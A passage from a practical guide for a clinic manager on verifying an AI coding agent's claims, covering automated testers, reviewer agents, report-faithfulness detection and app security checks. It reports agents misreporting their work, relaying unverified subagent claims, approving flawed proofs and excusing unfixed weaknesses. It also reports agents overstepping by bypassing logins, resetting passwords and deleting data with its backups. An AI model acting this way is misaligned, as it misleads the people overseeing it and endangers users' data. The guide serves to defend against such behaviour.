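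Replit puts the median cost of a testing session at $0.20, but a project may need many sessions. One user called the testing "way too slow and basically unusable" in the Replit forum thread *Automated Testing*, and another wrote in *Automated browser-based testing* that it was slow and used too many credits. In *Making user interface verification in IDE (not agent manager) is extremely slow*, a user of Google's Antigravity reported waiting at least 30 seconds for each click or typed entry. At that rate, testing a booking that takes 20 actions would take at least ten minutes.

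The office-chat company Slack measured similar times but much higher costs. Slack's *Agentic Testing* describes more than 200 runs in which agents carried out one of two tasks in the company's own software. When an agent operated the browser directly, a run took about 5 to 11 minutes and typically cost $15 to $30, or 75 to 150 times Replit's median. The two companies' figures may not cover comparable work, and Slack had not tried to reduce costs. Most of its cost came from sending the whole conversation back to the model at every turn. A separate agent that starts from a short plan has less to resend.

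Slack's trial also shows that a failed check may be the checker's fault. With the better of two ways to control the browser, agents completed every run of a simple task but failed about 12% of the runs of a longer one. With the other, they failed about 12% of the simple runs and 20% of the longer ones, mostly because of login trouble, timeouts and lost sessions. Before asking anyone to repair the app, the manager should ask to see what was on the screen when the test failed.

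A testing agent can do damage too. In *Agent 3 Experience & Feedback*, a Replit user lists complaints from at least four people that the agent's testing bypassed logins, reset passwords or mishandled the login process. The clinic's testing agent should use made-up patients and test logins, and the manager should try an ordinary login after it finishes.

### How well an automatic tester agrees with people

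Replit and the investment firm Georgian have measured a related tester against human judgment. In *ViBench* (Zhong, Vaezipoor and colleagues, 2026), nine models had to build web apps or add features to them, working from plain-language descriptions drawn from 15 applications. An automatic evaluator then used each app through a browser and agreed with human experts on 99% of 1,082 test steps.

Agreement on single steps is easier than agreement on a whole app. If each of 20 steps had an independent 99% chance of agreement, the evaluator would match the experts on all 20 only about 82% of the time. An agreement rate can also make a checker look better than it is when most steps work. If 95 steps out of 100 work, a checker that passes everything will agree with a careful person 95% of the time without finding any faults.

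ViBench differs from App Testing most in who writes the criteria. Vaezipoor says in *Vibe Check* that people wrote ViBench's test plans, which describe how a real user would work through features such as a booking flow. The 99% figure therefore applies to an agent following a human plan. It is little evidence of how an agent would do with a plan that the main agent wrote for its own work, even though ZenML reports that the evaluator draws on Replit's earlier research into self-testing. The clinic's manager can come closer to ViBench's conditions by writing the plan herself.

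Claude Opus 4.6 got 46% of the apps fully right at the first attempt, and GPT-5.2 got 42%. Vaezipoor, whose firm invests in Replit, reports that by May 2026 Opus 4.8 passed 87.8% of the tasks that involved building an app from scratch and GPT-5.5 passed 86.5%, so each still failed about one in eight. Seven of the original nine models also did worse extending their own code than extending a sound reference version, so a checker should repeat its old checks after each new feature.

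### The /goal evaluator and reviewing subagents

Claude Code has two built-in ways to get a second opinion, and neither involves trying the app as a patient would.

The first is the `/goal` command, which lets the user set a condition for finishing. Anthropic's *Keep Claude working toward a goal* explains that a small, fast model checks the condition after each turn. This model receives the condition and the conversation so far, and returns one of three verdicts: not yet met, met or impossible. If the verdict is "not yet met", Claude continues, using the small model's reason as guidance.

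The manager sets the criterion here, but the evaluator has no access of its own. According to Daily Dose of Data Science's *Claude Code's /goal Command*, it runs no commands and opens no files, and judges only what Claude has already brought into the conversation. "Online booking works" is therefore a poor condition, because a confident paragraph might satisfy it. A better one requires the evidence to appear:

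> /goal This conversation shows the full output of a test run made after the last code change, with no failed or skipped tests. It also shows a query result with the new row for a booking made through the page.

A run can end without Claude meeting the goal. The evaluator may have judged the goal impossible, an error may have cleared it, or Claude may have stalled. The manager should look for the entry that records the goal as achieved.

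The second option is a reviewing subagent, an agent that the main agent starts for one job. It starts with a fresh context and sees only the diff (the lines of code that changed) and the criteria, not the reasoning behind the change. Claude Code's `/code-review` skill starts one that looks for bugs, or the user can write her own review prompt. Reading the code can reveal problems that clicking through the app probably won't, such as the hidden rule in the school-trips app that deleted a county's schools along with the county.

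However, Anthropic warns that a reviewer asked to find gaps "will usually report some, even when the work is sound". Acting on every finding leads to extra code for situations that can't occur. Unlike a programmer, the clinic's manager can't easily tell such findings from serious ones. Anthropic suggests telling the reviewer to flag only gaps that affect correctness or the stated requirements. The manager can also ask the reviewer to describe each finding, where possible, as steps she can try on the screen.

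A reviewer can also read a fault without noticing it. In a follow-up to OverclaimBench, Smyth and colleagues gave a model a single file containing a flawed mathematical proof and asked it to sign the proof off. In some runs, the model restated the bad step correctly, without mentioning the change, and approved the file. It also said that every step had a justification, although the bad step had none. The researchers suggest that the model may have recognized a familiar argument and reconstructed it instead of checking the one in the file. A booking page is also familiar, so a reviewer might describe the usual rule against double bookings when the code contains a weaker one.

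| Checker | What it examines | Who sets the criteria | Where the result goes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replit's testing agent | The running app, its database and its logs | The main agent, guided by the builder's description | The main agent, with a recording for the builder |
| `/goal` evaluator | The conversation | The builder | Claude Code, which continues or stops |
| Reviewing subagent | The changed code | The builder, if she writes the review prompt | The main agent |
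| A new session that the builder starts | Whatever she gives it access to | The builder | The builder |

### Checking a report against the transcript

A second agent can also check the first agent's report. Yang and colleagues built FaithDetector, a program that does this using GPT-6 Astra. It picks out the checkable claims in a report and compares each one with the transcript up to that point, looking for the four kinds of unfaithful claim described earlier. For each claim, it gives a verdict, the evidence and a reason.

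The researchers compared FaithDetector with the same model given a plain request: "Can you find any unfaithful claims in the report?" The test covered 2,356 claims from 409 real reports, and the published rates imply that about one claim in five was unfaithful. FaithDetector caught 86.98% of the unfaithful claims (its recall), while the plain request caught 59.71%. When FaithDetector flagged a claim, it was right 90.93% of the time (its precision), compared with 78.75% for the plain request.

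| For every 100 unfaithful claims | FaithDetector | Plain request |
|---|---|---|
| Caught | about 87 | about 60 |
| Missed | about 13 | about 40 |
| False alarms about other claims | about 9 | about 16 |

Even the plain request helps. About 20% of all the claims were unfaithful, compared with about 10% of the claims it did not flag and about 3% of those FaithDetector did not flag.

Both methods used the transcript as well as the report. If the manager pastes only the report into another chatbot and asks whether it is true, the chatbot has nothing to compare it with, and she shouldn't expect even the 60%. Claude Code saves its conversations on the user's computer, so she can have a new session read the saved one. She should do this only if the work used invented patients, since a transcript may contain anything the agent read from the database.

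In one report, an agent claimed to have built a list with "infinite scroll", which loads more entries as the user moves down the page. The page had a "Load more" button instead. FaithDetector caught the difference, which was visible on the page, but the plain request did not. FaithDetector also raised a false alarm when an agent said that an installation command had created a file. The command normally creates that file, but the agent hadn't looked for it afterward.

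The comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the four categories, so adding them to a prompt may not produce the full improvement. A claim can also match the transcript and still mislead the manager, for example when an agent correctly reports that a weak test passed. Yang and colleagues say these checks should support a person's review rather than replace it, and they have not tested whether the alarms lead people to better decisions.

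### When an agent delegates to other agents

The manager might tell the main agent to use subagents, hoping that this will make the report more honest. Smyth and colleagues tested this with six Claude and GPT models on the five OverclaimBench reviews. In 600 runs the agent had to hand substantial parts of the review to subagents, and in another 600 it had to do everything itself.

| | Without subagents | With subagents |
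|---|---|---|
| Files covered, on average | 86.9% | 97.3% |
| Planted defects reported | 49.9% | 69.6% |
| Incomplete reviews, out of 600 | 342 | 195 |
| Share of incomplete reviews with a misleading report | 80.7% | 93.8% |

The total number of misleading reports fell from about 276 to 183, because fewer reviews were incomplete. But among the reviews that stayed incomplete, the share with misleading reports rose for the Claude models and stayed near 100% for the GPT models. With subagents, Fable 5 left 22 reviews incomplete, and all 22 reports were misleading.

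These subagents divided the work and did not check each other, so the experiment doesn't measure what an independent checker would add. It does suggest being careful about who reports a checker's result, because a main agent may see only a subagent's summary and then summarize that for the user. Smyth and colleagues quote Anthropic's acknowledgment, in the system card for Claude Opus 5, that the model "can relay claims from subagents to users without verifying them". If the clinic's agent writes, "An independent reviewer confirmed that bookings are saved", the manager should ask for the reviewer's own output.

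### An instruction for the second agent

The simplest way to avoid such relays is for the manager to open a new session herself and write the instruction. She first creates two test logins in the preview and gives the checker a read-only connection to the preview's database. Her instruction might read:

> Another agent built this booking app, and I want you to check it. Work only in the preview. Do not change code, settings or passwords, and do not repair anything. You may make bookings through the page, using invented patients and the two test logins below. Try to show that each of these claims is false. First, every booking adds one row to the appointments table, with the right doctor, date and time. Second, every booking sends a confirmation to the address the patient entered. Use my address, and I will check my inbox. Third, a patient can't see another patient's details, even by opening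 the web address of that patient's appointment. Then read the other agent's report and its saved transcript, and list every statement in the report that the transcript contradicts or doesn't support. For each claim, write "passed", "failed" or "not checked", with your steps, a screenshot, the query result or log lines you relied on, the time and the commit identifier. Report only problems that would affect a patient or our receptionist, or that make one of these claims false. If you find none, say so.

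The checker tries the app before it reads the report, so the first agent's assurances don't influence where it looks. It isn't allowed to repair anything, so the app stays the same while the manager investigates the findings, and she has a clear record of what was wrong.

If the two agents disagree, she shouldn't ask them to resolve it between themselves, because either may defer to the other just because it sounds confident. She can repeat the disputed step using a name she chooses and check whether the row appears.

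### Planting a fault to test the checker

The manager can find out whether the checker notices faults by giving it one that she already knows about. Smyth and colleagues validated the planted defects in OverclaimBench in a similar way. They confirmed that a model given the relevant files reported each defect, and that it stopped reporting the defect once they had removed it. For the clinic, the steps might be:

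1. The manager asks the first agent to make a separate copy of the preview, with its own invented data, and to remove the rule that stops one patient from opening another's appointment. The agent must not mention the change in the code or in the name of the commit, where the checker could read about it.
2. She logs in as one test patient and opens the other's appointment, to make sure that the fault is really there.
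3. She opens a new session and gives the checker its usual instruction, with the address of the broken copy. She leaves out the report and transcript, which might give the fault away.
4. She does the same in another new session with the sound version.
5. She deletes the broken copy and confirms that the commit identifier of the real preview hasn't changed.

| Broken copy | Sound version | What it suggests |
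|---|---|---|
| Reports the fault | Reports no such fault | The checker can detect this kind of fault |
| Reports the fault | Reports the same fault | It may raise this alarm whatever the app does |
| Misses the fault | Reports no such fault | Its "passed" on this claim means little |

If the checker misses a problem, she should read its steps to see whether it tried to open the other patient's appointment. In OverclaimBench, agents reported 83.2% of planted defects when they had read all the relevant lines, but 1.8% when they hadn't. If the checker didn't try, a more specific instruction may be enough. If it opened the appointment and still wrote "passed", she needs a different checker.

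Catching one planted fault is weak evidence that a checker works, so three different faults make a better trial. A checker that misses 40% of faults would still catch a single one 60% of the time, but it would catch all three only about 22% of the time, assuming each catch is independent. The second fault might save every booking an hour late, and the third might leave out the confirmation email for one doctor's patients.

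She can test the other half of the instruction without touching any code. She adds a sentence to the first agent's report before giving it to the checker, such as "Patients also receive a text message the day before their appointment". She never asked for text messages and the app doesn't send them. If the checker leaves that sentence off its list of unsupported statements, it probably didn't compare the report with the transcript carefully.

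The trial might take an hour and is worth doing before the clinic first relies on a checker, and again when the manager changes the checker's model or instruction.

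## Security, rare failures and the decision to accept

One genuine booking shows that patients can book online, but no number of failed attempts to read another patient's record can prove that nobody can do it. That claim covers every visitor, every page and every route, and each refusal shows only that one attempt failed. A single successful attempt, such as a checker opening another patient's appointment, does prove that the app leaks.

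Repeating the test helps less here than with bookings, because an attacker doesn't act at random. If one unusual request exposes the records, he will look for it and use it as often as he likes.

Four claims of this kind matter for the clinic. The manager can't prove any of them, but she can test something narrower.

| Claim | What would disprove it | What she can test instead |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody else can read the data | One stranger who opens one record | Particular people can't open particular records |
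| No data will be lost | One booking that nobody can recover | Last night's backup restores in full |
| The app copes with many users | One busy hour when it fails | Fifty patients can book at once |
| Costs stay bounded | One bill above the limit | The provider stops the service at a set amount |

The narrower test is almost as informative about costs, because the provider enforces the limit whatever the app does. But it leaves much of the privacy risk unchecked, because an intruder can pick a record or route that she didn't test.

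### Apps that worked and exposed their users' data

The founder of Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, said on X that he had not written a single line of its code. The site worked well enough to go viral in January 2026. *Hacking Moltbook* describes how researchers at Wiz, a cloud security company, browsed the site as ordinary users would. Within minutes they found the key to its Supabase database in the code that every visitor's browser downloads.

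Many apps built on Supabase send requests straight from the browser to the database using a key that anyone can see, so the visible key was not itself a mistake. Row-level security, a set of rules inside the database, determines which rows each person can read or change. Moltbook lacked those rules, so anyone with the key could read and edit every table. The researchers reached private messages, about 35,000 email addresses, and 1.5 million access tokens that would have let a stranger post as any agent on the site.

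The repair took four rounds. Moltbook's team first closed the tables that Wiz had reported, then several more. Wiz then found that strangers could still edit any post. After the team fixed that, Wiz found another open table with 29,631 email addresses. Without outside researchers, the team might well have stopped after the first round.

*Statement on CVE-2025-48757* (Palmer, 2025) describes the same weakness in apps built with Lovable. In March 2025, Palmer, who worked for Lovable's competitor Replit, changed one request on Linkable, a site that turned LinkedIn profiles into web pages, and received its whole table of users. He and a colleague then scanned the homepages of 1,645 projects in Lovable's showcase and found inadequate rules in 170 of them, or 10.3%. They didn't look behind any logins, so the true share may be higher. According to INCIBE's *CVE-2025-48757* (2025), Lovable disputes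 the official record of the flaw, arguing that each customer is responsible for protecting its own app's data.

Palmer returned to Linkable two months later. The database now restricted people who had logged in, but it still gave everything to requests without a login. He also added a record marked "paid" without paying. SC Media's *Lovable platform faces scrutiny over app vulnerabilities and data leak* reports a similar flaw in another app, where the login check blocked people who had logged in and admitted people who hadn't. That app exposed more than 18,000 users.

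The weakness is still common. KIberblick's *Lovable-Apps* (2026) describes a November 2026 analysis in which Crissy Field, a Hamburg security firm, examined 34,545 Lovable projects that used Supabase. Of these, 24,664 sent database records to a visitor who hadn't logged in, and 7,403 of those sent records containing email addresses. Some of the addresses were public contacts or test data, so these figures are not counts of leaks. The sample doesn't represent all Lovable apps, and Crissy Field sells security reviews.

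### How often working code is also secure

*Last Secure Code Benchmark* (Wu, Ge and colleagues, 2026) took 150 real vulnerabilities, removed the code around each one, and had six models write the missing code. Each vulnerability was used at three scales, from a single function to a large part of the project, for a total of 450 tasks. The instructions described what the software should do and never mentioned security. Hidden tests then checked whether the code worked and whether it withstood attacks.

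Five of the six models produced working code in about 90% of the tasks, and the sixth did so in 73.6%. Claude Fable 5 had the highest share of tasks in which the code both worked and withstood the attacks, at 25.1%. These results show that a working feature is weak evidence of a secure one. They don't measure how many ordinary apps are secure, because every task came from a place where a real project had gone wrong and the researchers favored difficult cases.

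An agent's own tests can miss the problem too. In one run, Kimi K3 rebuilt a feature that imports files, wrote 33 checks for it and fixed a fault along the way. The code passed all 14 hidden tests of whether the feature worked, but all four attacks on it succeeded because an uploaded file could make the program create internal components that the user should not have been able to create.

The models did worst where security depended on an unstated policy. They succeeded in 18.3% of attempts when the code had to control who could do what, and in one of 144 attempts (0.7%) when it had to withhold certain information. Adding a sentence that asked for secure code raised GPT-5.6 Sol's combined result from 24.7% to 46.2% and helped two other models almost as much, but it barely helped DeepSeek V4 Pro. Success rates for withholding information stayed very low for all the models, since a general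 reminder doesn't specify which data to withhold.

The clinic's manager knows that policy better than any programmer, and can write it into her request:

> A visitor who hasn't logged in may see only the doctors' names and free times. A patient may see, change and cancel only her own appointments. Our receptionist may see all appointments. Enforce these rules in the database as well as on the pages, and refuse anything I haven't listed.

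Wu and colleagues didn't test policies this specific, so nobody knows how much they help. At the least, she now has a list of things the app should refuse.

### The two-account test

She can try those refusals herself, first in the preview and then in the public app before any real patient uses it.

1. She creates patients A and B with different email addresses and books an appointment for each.
2. As A, she opens A's appointment, copies its web address and reloads the page.
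3. In a second browser, she logs in as B and pastes the address. The app should refuse, and none of A's details should appear.
4. If the address contains a number, she tries the numbers just above and below it while logged in as B.
5. Still as B, she opens the address of the receptionist's list.
6. She logs out and tries both addresses again. This can reveal an app like Linkable, which restricted only people who had logged in.

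The reload in step 2 is there because a page that is broken for everybody would otherwise look like a secure one.

If the database has no rules, B may see A's appointment in step 3, which reveals the problem. But the page may request only the logged-in user's appointments. B then gets a refusal, even though the database would return A's appointment to anyone whose request left out that condition. An attacker can bypass the page and write their own request, as Wiz and Palmer did. Some apps also use the same address for every page, so B has no link to A's appointment to paste.

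The manager can't easily write such a request, but a fresh agent session can:

> Work only in the preview, with the invented patients. Act as a stranger who has only the key that the app sends to every browser. Ask the database for every row of every table, and list each table with the number of rows you received. Repeat this as patient B. Then try to change patient A's appointment, both as the stranger and as patient B. Show me each request and its full output. Do not fix anything.

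If the preview holds four doctors and the two test patients, a good result looks like this:

| Table | Rows a stranger receives | Rows patient B receives |
|---|---|---|
| doctors | 4 | 4 |
| patients | 0 | 1 |
| appointments | 0 | 1 |

A wrong key would also produce zeros, but the doctors' rows show that the connection worked. She should then open A's appointment and check that it hasn't changed.

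Automatic scans are also worth running. Supabase's Security Advisor lists open tables. According to KIberblick, Lovable runs a quick scan whenever a builder publishes, but the builder has to start the more thorough "Deep scan" from the security view. Lovable warns that its scans don't guarantee complete security. Palmer complained that Lovable's 2025 scanner checked only whether a rule existed, not whether it was right, and called the result a "false sense of security".

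None of this covers a flaw in the platform the app is built on. CERT/CC's *Adalo Database API Enables Cross-App User Data Extraction* (2026) describes one in Adalo, a service for building apps without code. A logged-in user could retrieve complete user records from any app on the platform, whatever that app's settings, and the people building apps could not prevent or fix this.

### Restoring a backup

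"Your data is backed up" usually means a copy exists. To learn whether the clinic could use the copy, somebody has to restore it into a separate database, because restoring it over the live database would erase every booking made since the backup.

The appointments table shown earlier has 212 rows, and the last is Ruth Adler's booking at 08:03 on December 5. A backup from 02:00 that morning should restore 211 rows and end with Samuel Osei's appointment, unless somebody deleted a row after the backup. The manager compares the patients and doctors tables in the same way, then opens an old appointment and a recent one to check that the details are intact. A count of 150 would mean that the backup is incomplete, even if the backup page reports success. She should also note how long the restore took, and delete the restored copy afterwards because it contains real patients' data.

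The test also shows that the clinic could lose about eight bookings if a failure happened late in the day, because it makes one backup a night and takes forty online bookings in a five-day week.

A successful restore doesn't show that tomorrow's backup will work, or that files stored outside the database are backed up. The backup must also survive whatever destroys the original, and in the PocketOS case the agent deleted both. The clinic should therefore regularly export its tables to secure storage that the agent has no password for.

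### Many users and running costs

Forty bookings a week is a light load for almost any app. Many patients booking at once is harder to handle, and this might happen when the clinic opens a new month of appointments. The manager can have the agent simulate fifty patients booking different appointments simultaneously in the preview, using a mock mail service so that no real emails are sent. She should then find fifty new rows. In a second run, all fifty patients try to book the same appointment, and she should find exactly one new row. The public app may run on a different machine, so these tests give only a rough idea of its speed.

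A script can create far more traffic than patients do. Moltbook didn't limit how often one visitor could repeat an action (rate limiting), and Wiz found that anyone could register millions of agents with a simple loop. The clinic could allow five bookings an hour from one device, and the manager can test the limit by trying to make a sixth from the same device within the hour.

Such a script could also run up a bill if the app pays for each email or AI request. So could a leaked key to a paid service, and Palmer found several of those in Lovable apps. A spending cap in the provider's own settings is the best protection, but many services offer only an alert, which sends an email while the charges continue. If the clinic does reach a cap, its confirmation emails may stop.

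### Whether these checks create false confidence

A security specialist could object that a layperson's checks do more harm than good. They tend to catch faults that appear on a screen and miss the ones that expose a whole database. Seeing many passed checks might even lead the clinic to use the app with real patients, when it would otherwise have kept it as an experiment.

Some invented numbers show how serious this is. Suppose 250 of 1,000 apps are secure. Of the secure apps, 98% pass the two-account test, but so do 60% of the insecure ones, because their faults are in the parts of the app behind the pages.

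| | Secure apps | Insecure apps | What the result means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test passes | 245 | 450 | The app is secure about 35% of the time |
| Test fails | 5 | 300 | The app is insecure about 98% of the time |

A pass raises the chance that the app is secure from 25% to only 35%, so a manager who accepted the app because it passed would be wrong about two times in three.

The checks are still useful because many exposures are simple enough for anyone to find. Popular AI (2026) reports in *Researchers found 35,578 Grok-built apps open to strangers* that these apps opened without a sign-in, and that one displayed an intensive care patient's clinical briefing. Opening the link in a private window would have revealed the missing sign-in. With some other tools, apps were public unless the user changed a setting, according to Axios' *AI vibe-coding apps leak sensitive data* (2026). Skipping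 the checks wouldn't make the clinic more cautious, because the agent's report already sounds confident.

The objection is right about passed checks, but failed ones still matter. If one of the manager's own privacy tests fails, that should be enough to stop the launch, but she shouldn't approve a launch just because her tests pass. The objection is much weaker for saved bookings, because she can look at the exact row the claim is about. Wu and colleagues tested code, not the people who accept it, so it is not known how often a passed check reassures laypeople too much.

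### How much evidence to require

The evidence should depend on how much harm a false claim would do and whether anyone could undo it.

| | The clinic can undo the harm | Nobody can undo the harm |
|---|---|---|
| **Minor harm** | Look at the page | Try it once with a challenge input |
| **Serious harm** | Use challenge inputs and an independent record, and prepare a way to recover | Do all of that, and have a person with security experience attack the app |

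Wrong opening hours belong in the top left, and a clumsy email to every patient belongs in the top right because nobody can unsend it. The clinic's three claims all belong in the bottom row.

| Claim | Harm if it is false | Can the clinic undo it? | Evidence required | If the evidence is missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bookings are saved | A patient arrives and nobody expects her | Usually, if staff notice in time | The manager's own booking in the production table, thirty clean bookings before launch, and a restored backup | Keep taking bookings by telephone |
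| Confirmation emails are sent | A patient forgets or doubts her appointment | Yes, with a phone call | Emails with the right details in two inboxes at different email companies | Launch without the emails, and tell patients to write down the time |
| Patients cannot see each other's records | A stranger learns who is seeing which doctor, and perhaps why | No | The two-account test, the direct requests, a clean scan, and an outside reviewer who fails to get in | Don't put real patients in the app |

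She can sometimes reduce the harm instead of adding evidence. If the clinic opens online booking for only one doctor and the receptionist phones those patients to confirm, a lost booking does little damage. This works less well for privacy, because even a leak of ten records can't be undone.

The reviewer should have experience attacking web apps, not just building them. The manager supplies her policy, the two test logins and written permission to attack the preview. According to KIberblick, Crissy Field recommends a review before real data goes into an app and again after major changes. Crissy Field sells reviews, so it benefits from this advice, but the repeated repairs at Moltbook support the recommendation.

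Adding a second AI model is cheaper. For 44.0% of the tasks, at least one of the six models that Wu and colleagues tested wrote working, secure code. The best single model did so for 25.1%, so models miss different things. All six failed on the other 56.0%. A human reviewer can't prove that nobody will ever get in either, but an experienced person's failed attempt to break in is much stronger evidence than a page that refuses patient B.

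### When the evidence contradicts the report

If the agent reports that patients can't see each other's records, but B's screen shows A's appointment, it is better for the manager to repeat the check than to ask the agent why. An agent can produce a convincing reason for almost anything. In the experiments by Wu and colleagues, Kimi K3 sometimes left a weakness unrepaired on the grounds that its own test was "too strict".

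1. **Keep the failed artifact.** Before the agent touches anything, she saves the whole screen with its address, the time and the commit identifier. Without this, a later repair could leave her unable to show what went wrong.
2. **Repeat the check on the same version.** She follows the same steps with two new patients. If the failure returns, she has a fault that the agent can reproduce. If it doesn't, the claim is still unsettled, because the fault may come and go.
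3. **Send facts.** She reports the failed step and has the agent reproduce the failure before it changes any code.
4. **Check the repair herself.** She repeats the failed steps, then tries a variation, such as canceling A's appointment as B.
5. **Treat the agent's other claims as unchecked.** One false claim often comes with others, as Yang and colleagues found. Results that she obtained herself still count, as long as the repair didn't change that part of the app.

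If the exposed records belong to real patients, she should take the app offline before anything else, and keep the logs. In the European Union, the clinic may have to notify the data protection authority within 72 hours of learning about the exposure, so it needs legal advice the same day.

### When to leave a feature out

The manager should set a stopping point before she gets tired of the project. A disputed claim usually takes only a few more messages to settle, so a check that still fails after three attempted repairs suggests that the agent doesn't understand the fault. She can then return to the last commit that passed, drop the feature or hire a programmer. A single failure that exposes records is enough reason to hire one, because fixing the hole she found does little to rule out others.

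She should also stop when she can't get the evidence at all. If the clinic can't pay for a security review, dropping patient logins and having patients phone to change appointments would still leave names and appointments in the database. Moltbook's database was open to people who had never logged in, so removing the login page might not protect the clinic's records.

Storing less information is safer. The app could drop the "reason for visit" box and ask only for a first name, a telephone number and a preferred time, which the receptionist then confirms by phone and enters in the clinic's existing calendar. Even a name beside a specialist's appointment can reveal something about a patient's health, so the app should delete each request once the receptionist has dealt with it. The clinic should also keep patients' details out of its chat with the agent. OECD's *Lovable AI App Builder Exposes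 Sensitive User Data via API Flaw* (2026) describes a fault in Lovable's own platform that exposed chat histories, source code and customer records from thousands of projects to outsiders, though Lovable denied a data breach. Patient details pasted into that chat would have been at risk however well the clinic had tested its app.
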